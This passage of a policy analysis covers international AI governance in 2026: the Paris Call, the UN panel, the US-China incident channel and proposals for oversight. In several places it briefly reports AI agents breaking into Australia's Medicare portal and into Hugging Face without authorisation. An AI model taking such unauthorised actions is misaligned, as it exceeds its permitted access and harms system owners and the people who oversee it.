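| Paris Call for AI safety and security | Nine states and nine companies, on the Dutch government's list | Voluntary | Non-sensitive test results and warnings of serious incidents | None | None |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Voluntary | Testing methods and results | None | None |
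| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Non-binding UN resolution | Reviews of research and countries' experience | None | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not settled | Chinese proposal | Technical help and experience | None in the 2025 proposal | None in the 2025 proposal |
| White House accord | Six US companies | Voluntary | An outside auditor's findings | An auditor, with the company's consent | None in law |

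The network of AI institutes began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members renamed it in December 2025. Members run the same tests on the same models to learn why their results differ, much as the Basel Committee did with banks' risk estimates. The network includes the United States but not China.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel reviews research on civilian AI without recommending policies, and governments discuss its findings at the dialogue. Almost every country has a say in these bodies. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against.

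China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai in July 2025. China presents it mainly as a way to help poorer countries use AI. That could attract members, since most countries have no frontier developers to regulate and want better access to the technology.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court could enforce it.

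### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the American negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

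Trump and Xi then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for incidents. In its account of the agreement, the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had adopted it. The Chinese foreign ministry used "AI" in its own account, which is quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

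The September statements leave out almost everything an official would need to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, have suggested some answers. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, also suggests some, drawing on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators.

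| Open question | Suggested answer |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | An agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources (Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge), or serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital (Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution) |
| Who answers? | Technical staff in existing AI safety bodies or new ones (Triolo), and national leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems (Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution) |
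| What goes in a notice, and how soon? | An agreed list of facts and a deadline, with consequences for failing to report (Yuyuan Tantian) |
| How does each government find out? | Laws that make its own AI companies report serious incidents (Triolo) |

A trigger based only on damage would miss incidents that are harmless but easy to misread. If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had entered a Chinese health ministry's website instead, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to warn Beijing, but Chan's would not, because the break-in did little damage. Chinese investigators who found the intrusion themselves might then have taken it for an American intelligence operation. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, raises this danger, saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

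Neither trigger would help until somebody noticed the break-in and told the officials who run the channel. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so its government may learn of a break-in sooner than the US government would.

The government receiving a notice might also doubt it even if it were true, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Records of the agent's actions would make the notice more credible, but they might reveal how the agent works. Triolo expects the channel to survive periods of tension only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

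The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but agreed only in 1971 on some of the events that required a message. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to do so if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. The two countries were still enemies, and neither had to reveal how its weapons worked. A similar agreement on AI could start with a short list of events, such as the discovery of an AI agent inside the other country's power grid, hospitals or military networks.

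### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

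Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, reported its most specific result. After returning home, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi both wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

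The Shenzhen understanding covers more than nuclear weapons but is less precise. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or said what the human must do. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is involved but has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

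On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The working talks were supposed to be more concrete. Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda was to classify risks and agree on the scope, procedure and deadlines for incident notices. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, proposed in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round was set for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an agreed text from that round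 by early December.

The dispute over chips got worse on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the Treasury under Bessent was behind both the safety dialogue and the new restriction.

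One advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, have enough authority to make deals. But it also makes the channel easy to suspend in a trade dispute, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. China has refused contact during a dispute before, when its defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The incident channel would be more likely to work when relations are bad if it were separate from the trade talks.

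### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) does not list Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom, but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI.

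The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta signed the White House accord, so they are apparently willing to make voluntary promises to their own government. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements. Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of AI and urging researchers to leave the "default path".

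Some of the promises are fairly clear. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Being able to shut a model down would help in a case like the Hugging Face attack, but not with open-weight models. Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public collection of testing tools and results. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

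Other promises are loosely worded. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires little of a company whose government has set none. On incidents, they only recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Paris Call contains no deadline that would have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare break-in sooner.

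The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a research and advocacy group, complains that the declaration is weak. That description is fair. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, so two signatories could find the same danger in a model and one could release it while the other held it back. It also creates no body to check whether signatories keep their promises. CeSIA helped lead a 2025 campaign for international "red lines" (uses and behaviours of AI that no government or company should allow), so it was likely to find a declaration without limits disappointing.

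A stricter declaration might have attracted fewer signatures. This one could still be useful if companies publish the shared test results, because outsiders could then compare developers and ask the careless ones to explain themselves. But this would affect only companies that signed and published honest results.

### Proposals for going further

Several prominent people and governments want more than this. Their proposals differ in what an agreement would do:

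| Function | Who proposes it | Closest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the pace of development | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | None |
| Carry out the most advanced research together | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | None |
| Monitor dangerous projects | Hassabis and Bill Gates | None |
| Require risk assessments and independent tests before release | Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries | Voluntary testing by national institutes |
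| Provide independent oversight in a multilateral framework | António Guterres of the UN | The UN panel and dialogue, which have no powers over developers |

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic has begun the first step. A handful of American companies could start the second if antitrust law allowed it, but if only they slowed down, others could catch up and, as in Gan's model, the global risk could rise. The third step therefore has to follow before the leading companies lose their advantage.

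Hassabis suggested in 2025 that countries do the final stages of research together, as physicists do at the European laboratory CERN. He also proposed an IAEA-like body to monitor unsafe projects and a third organisation, with many member countries, to help decide how to use the technology. In 2023, Gates had called for a global body similar to the IAEA. A joint laboratory would remove much of the reason to race, but the leading countries and companies would have to share their most valuable secrets from the start. The Baruch Plan, which included a similar requirement, failed.

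The Finnish and Norwegian proposal looks easier to start, even though it includes a new international agency. A group of countries could require a risk assessment before anyone sold a model in their markets, without waiting for the United States or China to agree. But those countries would have to be willing to go without a model if its developer refused the assessment. Finland and Norway also signed the Paris Call, which contains none of the compulsory parts of their own plan, presumably because they preferred a weak agreement that included OpenAI and Anthropic to no agreement with them.

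UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in November for a multilateral framework with independent oversight. It would give a say to countries that have no frontier developers but suffer from accidents and misuse. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade member states, which would lose some of their own power by granting the UN power over AI companies.

### The American case against new restrictions

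The US government objects to this kind of oversight on principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump fears that rules would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", which he considers "almost completely good".

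Bessent also argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. This is a reasonable objection to restrictions that bind only American companies, but a weaker one to restrictions that both countries accept and can check. An American lead also does not protect anyone from American companies' own accidents, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal came from an American company.

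The US government's position may be narrower than its slogans. It opposes international bodies with power over American companies, but it has used export controls on one of those companies, signed an accord with six of them and announced guardrails with China. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations. A bilateral deal that left each government in charge of its own developers would be compatible with these statements and actions.

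### Rivalry, crisis or small steps

The pessimists expect no enforceable agreement from these talks soon. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, argued that rivalry between the major powers was blocking one and expected progress only after a crisis. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, also sees rivalry as the obstacle. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits.

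Others expect narrow cooperation to work now. Sisson does not expect a breakthrough but thinks a modest agreement could become the foundation for further agreements. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but he thinks Trump is more willing to allow talks because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, that willingness could disappear as China catches up.

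Events since March partly support both sides. The pessimists were right about enforcement, since no new arrangement includes inspections or penalties. The US refusal to sign even a voluntary declaration in Paris, and the chip rule just before the Shenzhen meeting, also fit their account. But the US and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents only six months after the Chatham House paper, without a catastrophe to prompt them.

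The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of agreement. The incident channel is a shallow agreement in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because neither country gains much by hiding an accident that the other might mistake for an attack. Its success would therefore be weak evidence that the two countries could keep to a limit on training. The better test of the optimists' view is whether the channel acquires definitions, staff and regular use. Two months of talks had publicly produced none of these.

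The summer's break-ins came before the September agreement and may have encouraged it. If so, embarrassing accidents can be enough for a small step, contrary to the claim that only a crisis will bring progress. Larger crises have had mixed results. The 2008 financial crash led to much stricter capital rules, while Fukushima led only to a non-binding declaration on the safety of existing reactors. A serious AI accident could also make cooperation harder if each government blamed the other.

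The agreements governments reach after a crisis seem to depend partly on earlier preparation. Governments adopted the convention on early notification only five months after Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on which accidents to report and what information to exchange. Those guidelines were voluntary and dated from January 1985, more than a year before the explosion.
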